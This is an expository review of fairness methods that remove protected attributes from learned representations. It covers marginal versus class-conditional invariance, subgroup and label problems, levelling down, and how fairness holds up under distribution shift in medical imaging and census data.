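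Akbari and colleagues explain that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the dependence between Z and race. The estimate may be accurate for the sample, where sentiment predicts race, but it is wrong for a population where the two are unrelated. The method also had no sentiment labels in this test, so it couldn't protect sentiment directly. A developer who has both sentiment and race labels could reweight the data before erasing anything, provided every combination of the two is well represented.

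### Attributes that nobody recorded

If some people's labels for A are missing, a second network can estimate them, and the adversary can train on both the real and estimated labels. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes this approach and warns that it doesn't work when too many labels are missing.

FLAC, the method of Sarridis and colleagues, replaces the labels with a classifier trained on other data. In their face experiments, these classifiers identified race, age or gender correctly for 90–99% of people. One task was to detect heavy make-up in celebrity photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. On people who broke the usual link between gender and make-up, accuracy was 55.2% with ordinary training and 79.1% with FLAC. Among competing methods that used the real gender labels, the best reached 63.5%.

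They also tried an ordinary model trained on the biased task as the source of information about bias, so that no step used gender labels. Accuracy on the same people was 79.4%. These large gains in prediction don't establish that a probe would fail to find gender in Z. The proof of independence assumes that training drives both losses to zero. FLAC also needs some examples that break the pattern, and handles only one source of bias at a time.

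### Wrong and coarse labels

Random errors in the labels do limited harm. If two groups are equally large and 10% of the recorded labels are wrong at random, every difference between the recorded groups is 80% of the true difference, so a measured gap of 8 percentage points means a true gap of 10. If Z is exactly independent of the recorded label, it is also independent of the true one.

Label errors are worse when they depend on a person's features. Because the race labels on the tweets depend partly on authors' words, a Black author who writes in standard English may well have the label "white". Making Z independent of these labels therefore mainly removes information about dialect, and may leave other clues to that author's race.

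Coarse labels can hide a disparity completely. Suppose a dataset records only "white" and "non-white", and the second category contains two groups of equal size. If a model accepts 50% of white applicants, 30% of one non-white group and 70% of the other, both recorded categories have an acceptance rate of 50%. The mutual information between the decision and the recorded attribute is then zero, so the penalty does not correct the disparity between the two non-white groups.

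### Combinations of attributes

The same thing happens when a developer penalises several attributes separately. Let A₁ be sex and A₂ be one of two ethnic groups, with all four combinations equally common. An employer who accepts only men from the first group and women from the second accepts half of each sex and half of each ethnic group. For the decision Ŷ, I(Ŷ;A₁) and I(Ŷ;A₂) are therefore zero, but I(Ŷ;A₁,A₂) is one bit. This is usually called fairness gerrymandering. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025), which penalises representations for dependence on several attributes, acknowledges that its experiments measure gaps only for each attribute, not for their combinations.

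Penalising the joint vector (A₁,A₂) solves the problem in principle. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out that independence from all the attributes jointly guarantees independence from each one and from every smaller combination. Monnier and colleagues' method, MIFair, applies such a penalty to predictions. They combined sex, race and relationship status, each with two values, into eight groups in the Adult census records. Before the penalty, the largest gaps in acceptance rates were between groups that shared no attribute value. A strong enough penalty brought every pair's acceptance rates within 20 percentage points, a common but generous threshold.

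Another test compared MIFair with an earlier method on 20 groups defined by sex and a finer division of race. The unfairness measure adds up how far each group's acceptance rate is from the overall rate. Without a penalty, unfairness was 1.10 and accuracy was 84.6%. MIFair's strongest setting reduced unfairness to 0.19 and accuracy to 78.8%, while the earlier method reduced them to 0.02 and 76.0%. MIFair kept more accuracy but left more inequality between groups, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour it.

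The number of groups is the main obstacle. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people has about ten in each. In a group of ten with a true acceptance rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) therefore enforces fairness only over sets of subgroups that are large enough. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) penalises only the part of a disparity that chance can't explain, so a real disparity in a small group may go uncorrected.

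*Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't use demographic groups. The method sorts medical images into clusters by appearance, then gives the cluster numbers to an existing fairness method as if they were a protected attribute. The paper proves that if every demographic group is a union of clusters, no group's average loss can exceed that of the worst cluster. But by the paper's own measure, the clusters matched gender, age and skin type only weakly, so the proof doesn't explain its results.

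On skin images and mammograms, using clusters instead of demographic labels reduced the average gap in AUC between groups for five of the six modified methods. The exception was FaMI, which penalises mutual information between the representation and the attribute. Its gap grew from 0.095 to 0.106, although its overall AUC rose slightly. Hidden clusters may therefore work better with methods that equalise losses than with methods that make Z independent of the cluster. In the skin images, the share of malignant cases ranged from 0% to 66% across clusters, so the cluster carries information about the diagnosis.

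### Who decides which proxies are legitimate?

Masroor and colleagues' skin images also show why a proxy can be worth keeping. In the cluster with the most malignant cases, 76% of patients were over 60, compared with 21% in the cluster with no malignant cases. Signs of cancer are therefore proxies for age, so a developer who penalises I(Z;A) with age as A makes the encoder less likely to represent them, and few people would consider the resulting diagnosis fairer.

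Penalising I(Z;A|Y) protects features that reveal the diagnosis Y, but it still removes any further use of age. Suppose an ambiguous mark is cancerous in 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones. If the two groups are equally common and Z contains no other information about age, the model estimates a risk of 12.5% for everyone with the mark. A clinic that orders a biopsy above 15% would test none of them, including the older patients who needed it. But many people would object to using age this way in a hiring model, even if it improved predictions.

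A more general penalty is I(Z;A|L), where L is a set of features that someone has declared legitimate. It penalises only the dependence between Z and A that L does not explain. If L is empty, this is the ordinary penalty. If L contains every input to the encoder, the penalty is zero whatever the encoder does, because Z adds nothing about A once the inputs are known. L can be any set between these extremes, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one.

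Choosing which attributes to protect involves the same kind of judgement. Monnier and colleagues treat relationship status in Adult as protected but leave marital status and age among the ordinary features. Marital status and relationship status overlap heavily, so their penalty also restricts the use of marital status. It restricts the use of age only where age correlates with one of the protected attributes. They say the choice depends on the application and leave it to the user. In medicine, clinicians and patients need to be involved in that choice, as well as developers. For lending, the regulator in McNamara and colleagues' scheme could set both lists before the bank receives any data.

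## Does an independent representation make decisions fair?

If a penalty removes all information about the protected attribute A from the representation Z, then Z is independent of A, a condition called marginal invariance. This guarantees that decisions based on Z satisfy demographic parity, which is only one definition of fairness. It doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups, and when the groups have different outcome rates, no useful model based on Z can achieve them.

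### Why equal rates conflict with equal errors

A decision Ŷ computed from Z alone inherits any independence that Z has, so marginal invariance implies demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds, meaning equal true-positive rates (TPR) and false-positive rates (FPR) across groups, because Ŷ then has the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome Y. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that the reverse doesn't hold, since parity requires only equal rates of positive decisions at one threshold, not the same distribution of scores in every group as marginal invariance does.

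To see when the two conflict, let π be the share of a group with a positive outcome. The model flags this share of the group:

π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR.

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, the shares flagged differ by

(π₁ − π₀) · (TPR − FPR).

This difference is zero only if the groups have equal outcome rates or the TPR equals the FPR. A model whose TPR equals its FPR flags people with and without the outcome equally often, so its flags don't help predict the outcome.

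Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people from each of two groups for a disease. The disease affects 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, and the model flags 40% of each:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 350 (TPR 0.7) | 160 (TPR 0.8) |
| Flagged, without the disease | 50 (FPR 0.1) | 240 (FPR 0.3) |
| All flagged | 400 | 400 |
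| Share of flagged people who are ill | 87.5% | 40% |

The model satisfies demographic parity exactly, but it misses a larger share of ill people in group 1 and flags healthy people three times as often in group 2. A model with group 1's error rates in both groups would satisfy equalized odds, but it would flag 40% of group 1 and 22% of group 2.

Parity can also hide unequal treatment when both groups have the same outcome rate. Suppose half the men and half the women who apply for a job would succeed in it. An encoder could output the true outcome for men and a coin toss for women. Its output is independent of sex, and an employer who follows it interviews half of each group. Every man who would succeed gets an interview, but only half the women who would succeed do. Class-conditional invariance excludes this encoder, and when outcome rates are equal it also implies marginal invariance.

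Neither kind of invariance produces calibrated scores when outcome rates differ between groups. Under marginal invariance, the groups have the same average score, so in the screening example that average must be wrong for at least one group. Under class-conditional invariance, the same score corresponds to a different probability of illness in each group. Suppose a score is three times as common among ill people as among healthy people, in both groups. A person with that score has a 75% chance of being ill in group 1 but a 43% chance in group 2. A doctor can correct for this only by using the patient's group.

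### Tests on seven tasks

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, detecting fluid in the lungs (edema) and detecting an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The protected attribute was sex, race or the racial composition of a community. They ran 1,800 experiments on the tabular data and 60 on the X-rays. For the main results they used fair normalizing flows, with a separate network for each group.

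For their main results, Parikh and colleagues widened the difference in outcome rates between groups by removing half the positive cases from the group with the lower rate, in both the training and the test data. For the X-rays, they removed half the positive images of women. In the Adult training data, this reduced the share of women with high incomes from 11% to 6%, while the share for men stayed at 31%.

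Each cell below gives the result for ordinary training, then marginal invariance, then class-conditional invariance:

| Task | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
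| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap on every task. On Adult, it also raised the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered AUC by 0.10. The conflict between parity and equalized odds is clearest on the Dutch census, where the equalized odds gap was six times as large as under ordinary training. The artificial widening of the difference in outcome rates explains little of this, because the equalized odds gap under marginal invariance was still 0.27 with the census's real rates.

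On COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, however, marginal invariance reduced the equalized odds gap. The proof allows this because it rules out only a gap of zero. On the X-ray tasks, a medium penalty reduced the gap more than a strong one, to 0.02 for edema and 0.01 for cardiomegaly, about as low as class-conditional invariance did. A likely explanation is that ordinary training exaggerates the real difference between the groups, a medium penalty corrects the exaggeration, and a strong one removes the real difference too.

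The Adult result depends on the decision threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. At a threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance instead lowered the equalized odds gap from 0.39 to 0.06. But the model made few positive predictions at that threshold, and its accuracy of 78% was about what predicting a low income for everyone would give.

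Class-conditional invariance looks better in the table, where it stayed within 0.03 of the ordinary AUC and reduced the equalized odds gap on every dataset except Communities and Crime, which has only about 400 test records. But these figures need caution because a seed-by-seed listing in the paper's appendix, for the same method and outcome rates, gives equalized odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult instead of 0.08, and 0.12 on COMPAS instead of 0.04. The two sets of figures agree for marginal invariance.

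Both methods made calibration worse, and marginal invariance harmed it more than class-conditional invariance did on every task. Parikh and colleagues measured how far each group's average score was from its actual outcome rate, then took the difference between the groups. On Adult, this difference was 0.02 with ordinary training, 0.15 with class-conditional invariance and 0.23 with marginal invariance. If marginal invariance were exact, the difference would equal the gap in outcome rates between the groups, about 0.25. On the Dutch census and Taiwan credit datasets, class-conditional invariance raised the difference by only 0.01.

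### Making groups equal by doing worse

A developer can close a gap in error rates by improving the model for the worse-off group or by making it worse for the better-off group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second approach levelling down and argue that it is common because most fairness measures record only the difference between groups. A model that misses 30% of cancers in both groups gets a perfect score on such a measure. One that misses 10% in one group and 20% in the other scores worse, even though it misses fewer cancers in both groups.

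Class-conditional invariance can make levelling down unavoidable. Suppose an encoder's only source of information about a disease is a blood test that is right for 95% of men and 75% of women, whether or not they are ill. Z can't be more informative about women's health than the test is. Class-conditional invariance requires Z to have the same relation to the outcome in both groups, so Z can't be more informative about men's health than the test is about women's. An encoder that also receives the patient's sex can satisfy the condition by reversing 22% of the men's results at random, which lowers accuracy for men to 75% without improving it for women. A better test would help women, but a penalty can't make the test more accurate.

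Parikh and colleagues describe levelling down as a known risk of class-conditional invariance but don't measure it group by group. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* reports each group's accuracy when comparing adversarial removal with ordinary training on medical images, across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. When the training and test images came from the same population, with no bias added, removal left both groups' accuracy about the same or lower in every combination. The losses were largest where the attribute was hardest to predict from the image. The paper suggests that in those images the features that reveal the attribute are more closely entangled with those that reveal disease.

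Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down most strongly where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine. They also argue that it fails to show equal concern for the people it harms, and that it can stigmatise the group whose equality seems to require that harm. They would instead set a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as the share of cancers a model must detect, and improve the model for any group that falls below it.

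The levelling-down objection applies only when one group's loss produces no gain for another. An employer with 100 interview slots who moves ten of them from men to women isn't levelling down, because women gain the slots that men lose. But missing more cancers among men does not help women. Demographic parity is therefore easier to defend for dividing a fixed number of places than for diagnosing disease.

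### What a representation contains and what a decision uses

A probe that predicts A from Z shows that Z contains information about A, but decisions may not depend on that information. Suppose Z consists of a test score and the applicant's sex, and the head gives sex a weight of zero. A probe can identify every applicant's sex from Z, even though changing that part of Z would not change any decision. An accurate model will also contain some group information whenever outcome rates differ between groups, because the outcome helps to predict the group.

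In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. For each of 24 patient attributes, including sex, race and various illnesses, they removed the part of a frozen representation that varied linearly with the attribute. They then retrained a linear head and recorded how far its AUC fell, averaged over six models and ten X-ray findings such as pneumonia.

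| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to predict was almost irrelevant to the task. About half of the variation in these falls was explained by how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding. How easily a probe could predict the attribute explained very little more.

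A small fall doesn't prove that the original head ignored the attribute. The retrained head may have found other features that carry the same information, and a nonlinear probe still recovered sex and race from the edited representations with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. But the results show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a linear head needs an attribute.

Removing an attribute may also leave the gaps between groups unchanged. The models' AUC differed by an average of 0.071 between the best and worst of four racial groups, and linearly removing race reduced this gap only to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation, which are correlated with race, widened it to 0.079, because the classifier lost more useful information for some groups than for others. Kim and colleagues think the gap mainly reflects differences between groups in how findings appear and how common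 they are, along with sampling error in the smaller groups.

Other gaps do change after erasure. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE, the linear erasure method, to erase sex, race and age together from frozen representations of chest X-rays from 15,000 patients, then trained new heads. Their main fairness measure was underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model labels X-rays that show disease as having no finding.

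Before erasure, patients under 40 had a higher underdiagnosis rate than patients aged 60 to 80. The gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one image model, BiomedCLIP, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with another, RAD-DINO. The gap for patients aged 40 to 60 also narrowed with both models. Overall AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. For patients over 80, however, the BiomedCLIP gap changed from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 points against them. The figures come from three random seeds. The gaps alone don't show whether the model missed fewer young patients or more older ones.

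Kim and colleagues also removed age, along with the two heart conditions, and found no systematic narrowing of the gaps between age groups. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues measured the AUC within each group, which can stay the same when underdiagnosis changes. If a model lowers every young patient's risk score by the same amount, their ranking and AUC don't change, but more ill young patients fall below a fixed threshold. Erasing age can correct this kind of shift, which would reduce underdiagnosis without affecting the AUC.

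Askari and Golnari also tested whether erasure protects against membership inference, an attack that tries to infer from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a particular person's record. Askari and Golnari trained 200 heads, each on a random half of the patients, and compared the outputs for each patient between heads trained on that patient's record and heads that weren't. Erasure made almost no difference. For the larger heads, the attack's AUC went from 0.698 to 0.700 with BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 with RAD-DINO. In the main dataset, patients whose sex, race or age was easier to predict were no easier to identify as training members.

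Cutting training from 30 passes through the data to 5 worked much better, reducing the attack's AUC on RAD-DINO from 0.907 to 0.694 with no loss of diagnostic AUC. Removing A may make it harder to infer someone's race from Z, but developers should not expect it to hide whose records were in the training data. The study used only linear erasure, and a neural network still predicted sex from RAD-DINO's edited representations with an AUC of 0.994, so complete removal might still affect membership inference.

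A model's decisions can differ little between groups even when its representation encodes the protected attribute. When Parikh and colleagues tried gradient reversal on the edema task, the equalized odds gap averaged only 0.03, but probes still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.95.

### When removal is the right choice

Demographic parity makes sense when an equal share is itself the goal. For example, a city offering free places on a training course may decide that past completion rates are a bad reason to offer one group fewer places. Parity also has little downside when the groups' outcome rates are nearly equal, because it no longer conflicts with equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues advise against marginal invariance in other cases and see no reason to prefer it to class-conditional invariance.

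That advice is too strong when the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination, since a model that perfectly copies biased managers' decisions satisfies equalized odds. Marginal invariance can still equalise acceptance rates, but it can't correct the labels the classifier learns from. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* tested this by corrupting one group's disease labels in the training data and evaluating models on correct labels, and found that adversarially removing group information worked little better than ordinary training.

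An organisation with a single task may be able to achieve parity without changing Z. On the Dutch census, Parikh and colleagues equalised the distribution of the final score instead of the whole representation. The parity gap was again about 0.01, but AUC was 0.81 rather than 0.71. The equalized odds gap was 0.26, so parity still conflicted with equalized odds.

The argument for removing A from Z is strongest when the developer doesn't know how others will use Z. Madras and colleagues describe two kinds of company that might buy a representation. An indifferent buyer wants accurate predictions and doesn't care whether they are fair, while an adversarial buyer tries to discriminate. If marginal invariance holds exactly, neither buyer can violate demographic parity using Z alone, whatever outcome it predicts. Class-conditional invariance doesn't protect against unfairness for every outcome,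 because it is defined for only one. A representation that gives equal error rates for predicting loan repayment may give very unequal ones for predicting illness.

Madras and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on health insurance records, with age over or under 70 as the protected attribute. They trained an encoder with an adversary that received a measure of each patient's risk of death, then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. On average, the gaps in error rates were about 20% smaller than for classifiers trained on the raw data, and their method had the smallest gaps on seven of the ten tasks among the five methods compared. These results are encouraging, but their theorem covers only the original outcome, so it doesn't guarantee smaller gaps on new tasks. A probe predicted the age group from the representation with 76.1% accuracy,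 slightly above the 74% from always guessing the larger group.

*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) retested several methods on tasks they had not been trained for, including some from the same health records, with less encouraging results. The methods did worse when the new task had little connection to the original one, and some parity gaps on the health data were larger than those of the unfair baseline. Exact marginal invariance would have made the gaps zero, so the representations must have leaked information about A. The gaps may have been larger because a classifier relies more on any remaining trace of A when Z contains little useful information about the new task.

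*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that the benefits of fair representations depend critically on how completely the developer removes the association with the protected attribute. It describes this as a challenge for auditors and regulators as well as developers.

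## Does removal hold up under distribution shift?

Invariance depends on the population as well as the encoder. A representation Z can be independent of the protected attribute A among one hospital's patients but reveal A among another's. Developers often train a model on one population and use it on another, and even a single bank's applicants change from year to year. Whether removal holds up under such a difference, called a distribution shift, depends on what has changed.

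### Four kinds of change

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs within a group (covariate shift) | The chance of the outcome for people with given features | More women under 30 apply for a job |
| A group's outcome rate (label shift or prevalence shift) | The inputs of people with each outcome in each group | A disease spreads in one group |
| How A relates to the features | The task and the groups' outcome rates | Postcode matches sex in one city but not in another |
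| The task | The population | An insurer reuses a representation to predict a different illness |

These changes often happen together. A change in the groups' relative sizes is harmless by itself, because exact invariance and demographic parity both depend only on the distribution within each group.

An encoder that relies on an old relationship between A and the features can reveal A once that relationship changes. In the synthetic example from Zhang and colleagues, a measurement u was one unit higher on average in the group with r = 1, so u − r had the same distribution in both groups. Suppose the groups have the same average measurement in a new population. The encoder still subtracts r, which creates a difference between the groups by making Z one unit lower on average in the group with r = 1. If u has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, a probe can predict A from Z with an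 AUC of 0.76, although it could do no better than chance using u alone.

### When outcome rates change

Class-conditional invariance survives a change in outcome rates if the inputs of people with each outcome stay the same within each group. Let P be the training population and Q the new one, and assume that

P(x|y,a) = Q(x|y,a) for every outcome y and group a.

The encoder hasn't changed, so Z also keeps its distribution within each outcome and group: P(z|y,a) = Q(z|y,a). Under class-conditional invariance, P(z|y,a) is the same for every group, so Q(z|y,a) is too. The invariance therefore holds in Q, and so does equalized odds.

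Marginal invariance has no such protection. Let π be a group's outcome rate in Q. The distribution of Z in that group is

Q(z|a) = π · P(z|Y=1,a) + (1 − π) · P(z|Y=0,a).

If the group's outcome rate rises by δ, this distribution changes by

δ · [P(z|Y=1,a) − P(z|Y=0,a)].

If the other group's outcome rate stays the same, the two groups' distributions can remain equal only if the bracket is zero, which means that Z carries no information about the outcome in the group that changed. A useful representation therefore loses marginal invariance when only one group's outcome rate changes.

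The disease-screening model that flags 40% of each group shows how this affects decisions. The disease affected 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, and in group 2 the model had a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. If the disease rate in group 2 rises to 50%, the model flags

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%

of group 2 and still 40% of group 1. The two groups now have the same disease rate, so parity and equalized odds no longer conflict, but the model violates both. A model with group 1's error rates in both groups would have flagged 22% of group 2 before the change and 40% after it. It would have kept equalized odds and gained parity.

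Parikh and colleagues confirmed the proof on tabular data. They trained models on data in which both groups had the same outcome rate, then tested them on versions with increasingly unequal rates. In the most extreme version, they removed 75% of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. The parity gap of the marginally invariant model grew from 0.02 to 0.19. The equalized odds gap of the class-conditionally invariant model fell slightly, from 0.05 to 0.03, but its parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32. Class-conditional invariance therefore doesn't help a developer who needs parity to hold when the groups' outcome rates diverge.

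Deleting cases at random doesn't change the distribution of inputs among ill people or among healthy people, so this experiment satisfies the proof's assumption by design. Real changes in disease rates may not satisfy it. Parikh and colleagues suggest that new diagnostic criteria could raise a group's disease rate, but new criteria usually also change which patients count as ill. If they add milder cases, the distribution of inputs among ill patients changes too, and the proof no longer applies.

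### How large can the gap become?

A developer who can't expect fairness to survive exactly may still want to limit the damage. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derived worst-case limits for any decision rule, whether or not its developer removed A. For two groups and a change in outcome rates, the limit is

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + B₀ · |TPR₀ − FPR₀| + B₁ · |TPR₁ − FPR₁|,

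where Bₐ is the largest change in group a's outcome rate that the developer expects. In the screening example, only group 2 changes, and the limit is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15, exactly the gap that appears. When both groups' outcome rates rise together, the real gap can be much smaller than the limit, which always assumes that the changes push the groups apart.

An accurate model has a large difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates, so its parity gap changes more when outcome rates change. This probably explains why the class-conditionally invariant model lost more parity than the marginally invariant one in Parikh and colleagues' experiment.

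For a change in inputs, let ω(x) be how many times more common an input x is in the new population than in the old one, within a group. The group's acceptance rate changes by the covariance between ω and the decision, measured in the old population. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + Σₐ √( βₐ(1 − βₐ) · Var(ωₐ) ),

where βₐ is group a's old acceptance rate. Suppose an employer accepts 40% of female applicants, and the share of them who are under 30 rises from 50% to 60%. Then ω is 1.2 for the younger women and 0.8 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The limit on the change is √0.24 × 0.2, or about 10 percentage points. If only the age mix has changed, the true worst case is 8 points, which happens when the employer accepts only women under 30.

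Chen and colleagues compared these limits with real changes in about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. When they applied classifiers trained on 2014 data to the same state in 2018, the outcome-rate limit exceeded the actual change in the gap but had the same order of magnitude. When they moved classifiers between states, the input limit on the parity gap was useful only for some decision thresholds.

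To use either limit, a developer must know in advance how much the population might change. The second limit also fails completely for inputs that never occurred in the old population, such as images from a new type of scanner, because ω is then infinite.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

The largest test of removal across real populations comes from medicine. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston. This number covers every combination of:

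- four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no finding at all;
- four attributes: age, race, sex, and sex combined with race;
- six training methods, with 12 settings and three random seeds for each.

The methods included ordinary training, gradient reversal and a version of adversarial removal that takes the diagnosis into account. Two others gave more weight to disadvantaged or under-represented groups, and the last averaged the model's weights over training. The outside test data came from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Yang and colleagues measured fairness by the gap between two groups in how often the model missed disease. For age, they compared patients aged 18 to 40 with patients over 80.

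Removal worked in-distribution, on the Boston data. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had an age gap of about 20 percentage points, and gradient reversal could close it while keeping a similar AUC. Models that encoded more about an attribute also tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five task–attribute pairs for which the paper gives figures. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model needs an attribute, because they compared different attributes within the same models, while Yang and colleagues compared different models on the same attribute.

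Models with a good AUC on the original data usually kept it on the outside data, but their fairness did not transfer reliably. Across the 16 task–attribute pairs, the correlation between a model's fairness gap on the original data and its gap on the outside data varied widely. It was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, and −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung with sex and race combined. The correlation was negative in five pairs and positive but below 0.5 in another three. In the five negative pairs, a hospital that picked the model that was fairest on its own data would tend to get one that was less fair elsewhere.

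A simple identity shows why. For two groups,

gap elsewhere = gap at home + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate).

Training on home data can reduce the first term but doesn't control the other two. One ordinary model, trained on the California data to recognise X-rays with no finding, wrongly labelled ill patients healthy at almost the same rate for men and women there. On the Boston data, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men, producing a gap of 3.2 points.

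Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with only home data should choose a model. They excluded models whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model, then compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. For each combination, they measured how much the chosen model's gap exceeded the smallest gap any model achieved there. Choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the attribute gave a smaller average excess than choosing the model with the smallest home gap. In a separate comparison of six training methods, using the model with the smallest home gap from each, gradient reversal had the smallest average excess.

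The reported p-values, some as small as 10⁻⁹⁴, make these differences look more certain than they are. The test can't produce a value that small from 42 results per rule, so the calculation presumably treated 1,000 resamples of those results as separate observations. The 42 combinations also share five datasets, so they are far from independent. Removal does better on average, but it may not help at a particular hospital.

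### Was the removal complete?

Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies reported benefits because their methods left some information about A in the representation. On this view, a penalty helps when it removes only the group information that the task doesn't need.

The X-ray results fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues measured encoding only with logistic regression, a linear probe. After Parikh and colleagues used gradient reversal on X-rays, stronger probes could still recover sex. The models that transferred best may therefore have kept much of the attribute in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The results support choosing a model with less linearly readable group information, but they don't show that removing all group information would work even better.

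Parikh and colleagues didn't test their explanation at other hospitals either. That test would require training models at several penalty weights, measuring leakage with nonlinear probes, and comparing the gaps on outside data.

Gradient reversal beat the version that takes the diagnosis into account, even though the fairness measure was an error rate and class-conditional invariance is the kind proved to preserve error rates. That proof assumes that only outcome rates change between datasets. Yang and colleagues found significant differences in the images as well as in disease rates, so the assumption is unlikely to hold. They recommend monitoring each group's error rates wherever a hospital uses a model, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to validate clinical AI on outside data.

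### Using data from the new population

A developer may have data from the new population but no outcomes yet. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift where such data might help. In a subpopulation shift, the new population contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions. In a domain shift, it contains kinds of cases the model has never seen.

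Suppose a model's accuracy gap between two groups is zero on images from one scanner and 20 percentage points on images from another, and each scanner supplies the same share of both groups' images. If 90% of the images come from the first scanner, the overall gap is 2 points. If only 10% do, it is 18 points. A model that treats the groups equally on each scanner avoids this problem, as long as the two groups' shares still match. The training data can't be used to check for equal treatment on a scanner it doesn't include.

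An and colleagues found the same difference on synthetic images of coloured shapes. A model trained with the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues stayed accurate and fair when the proportion of large objects changed, but performed poorly when trained only on small objects and tested only on large ones.

They then added a form of consistency training, which uses unlabelled data from the new population:

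1. The current model predicts the outcome for each unlabelled image. Only confident predictions count.
2. The model trains to make the same prediction for an altered copy of the image, for example one with a different crop or different colours.
3. The training program calculates this loss separately for each combination of group and predicted outcome, and gives more weight to combinations with few confident predictions.
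4. The adversarial penalty continues to apply to the labelled data from the old population.

The method needs group labels for the new population but not outcomes. An and colleagues tested it on two collections of face photographs, with gender as the target and race as the protected attribute. The gaps below are for equalized odds, in percentage points:

| Training method | Gap, old photographs | Gap, new photographs | Accuracy, new photographs |
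|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 9.9 | 74.5% |
| Adversary | 2.4 | 9.8 | 74.4% |
| Adversary, unweighted consistency | 2.2 | 9.3 | 83.9% |
| Adversary, group-weighted consistency | 2.6 | 5.7 | 85.5% |
| CFair with a second adversary | 4.4 | 5.3 | 74.6% |

The adversary halved the gap on the old photographs but made no difference on the new ones. Unweighted consistency training raised accuracy by more than nine points but helped some groups more than others, so the gap remained. Group weighting reduced the gap to 5.7 points. An and colleagues combined CFair, which aligns the groups within each outcome, with a second adversary that made the two collections look alike. This combination produced about the same gap as group weighting but was much less accurate.

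Consistency training works only if the alterations resemble the real difference between the populations. When An and colleagues used only cropping and flipping, accuracy on the new photographs fell to about 77%, although the gap stayed small. Suitable alterations are harder to think of for tabular data, because slightly changing someone's income or age may change the true outcome.

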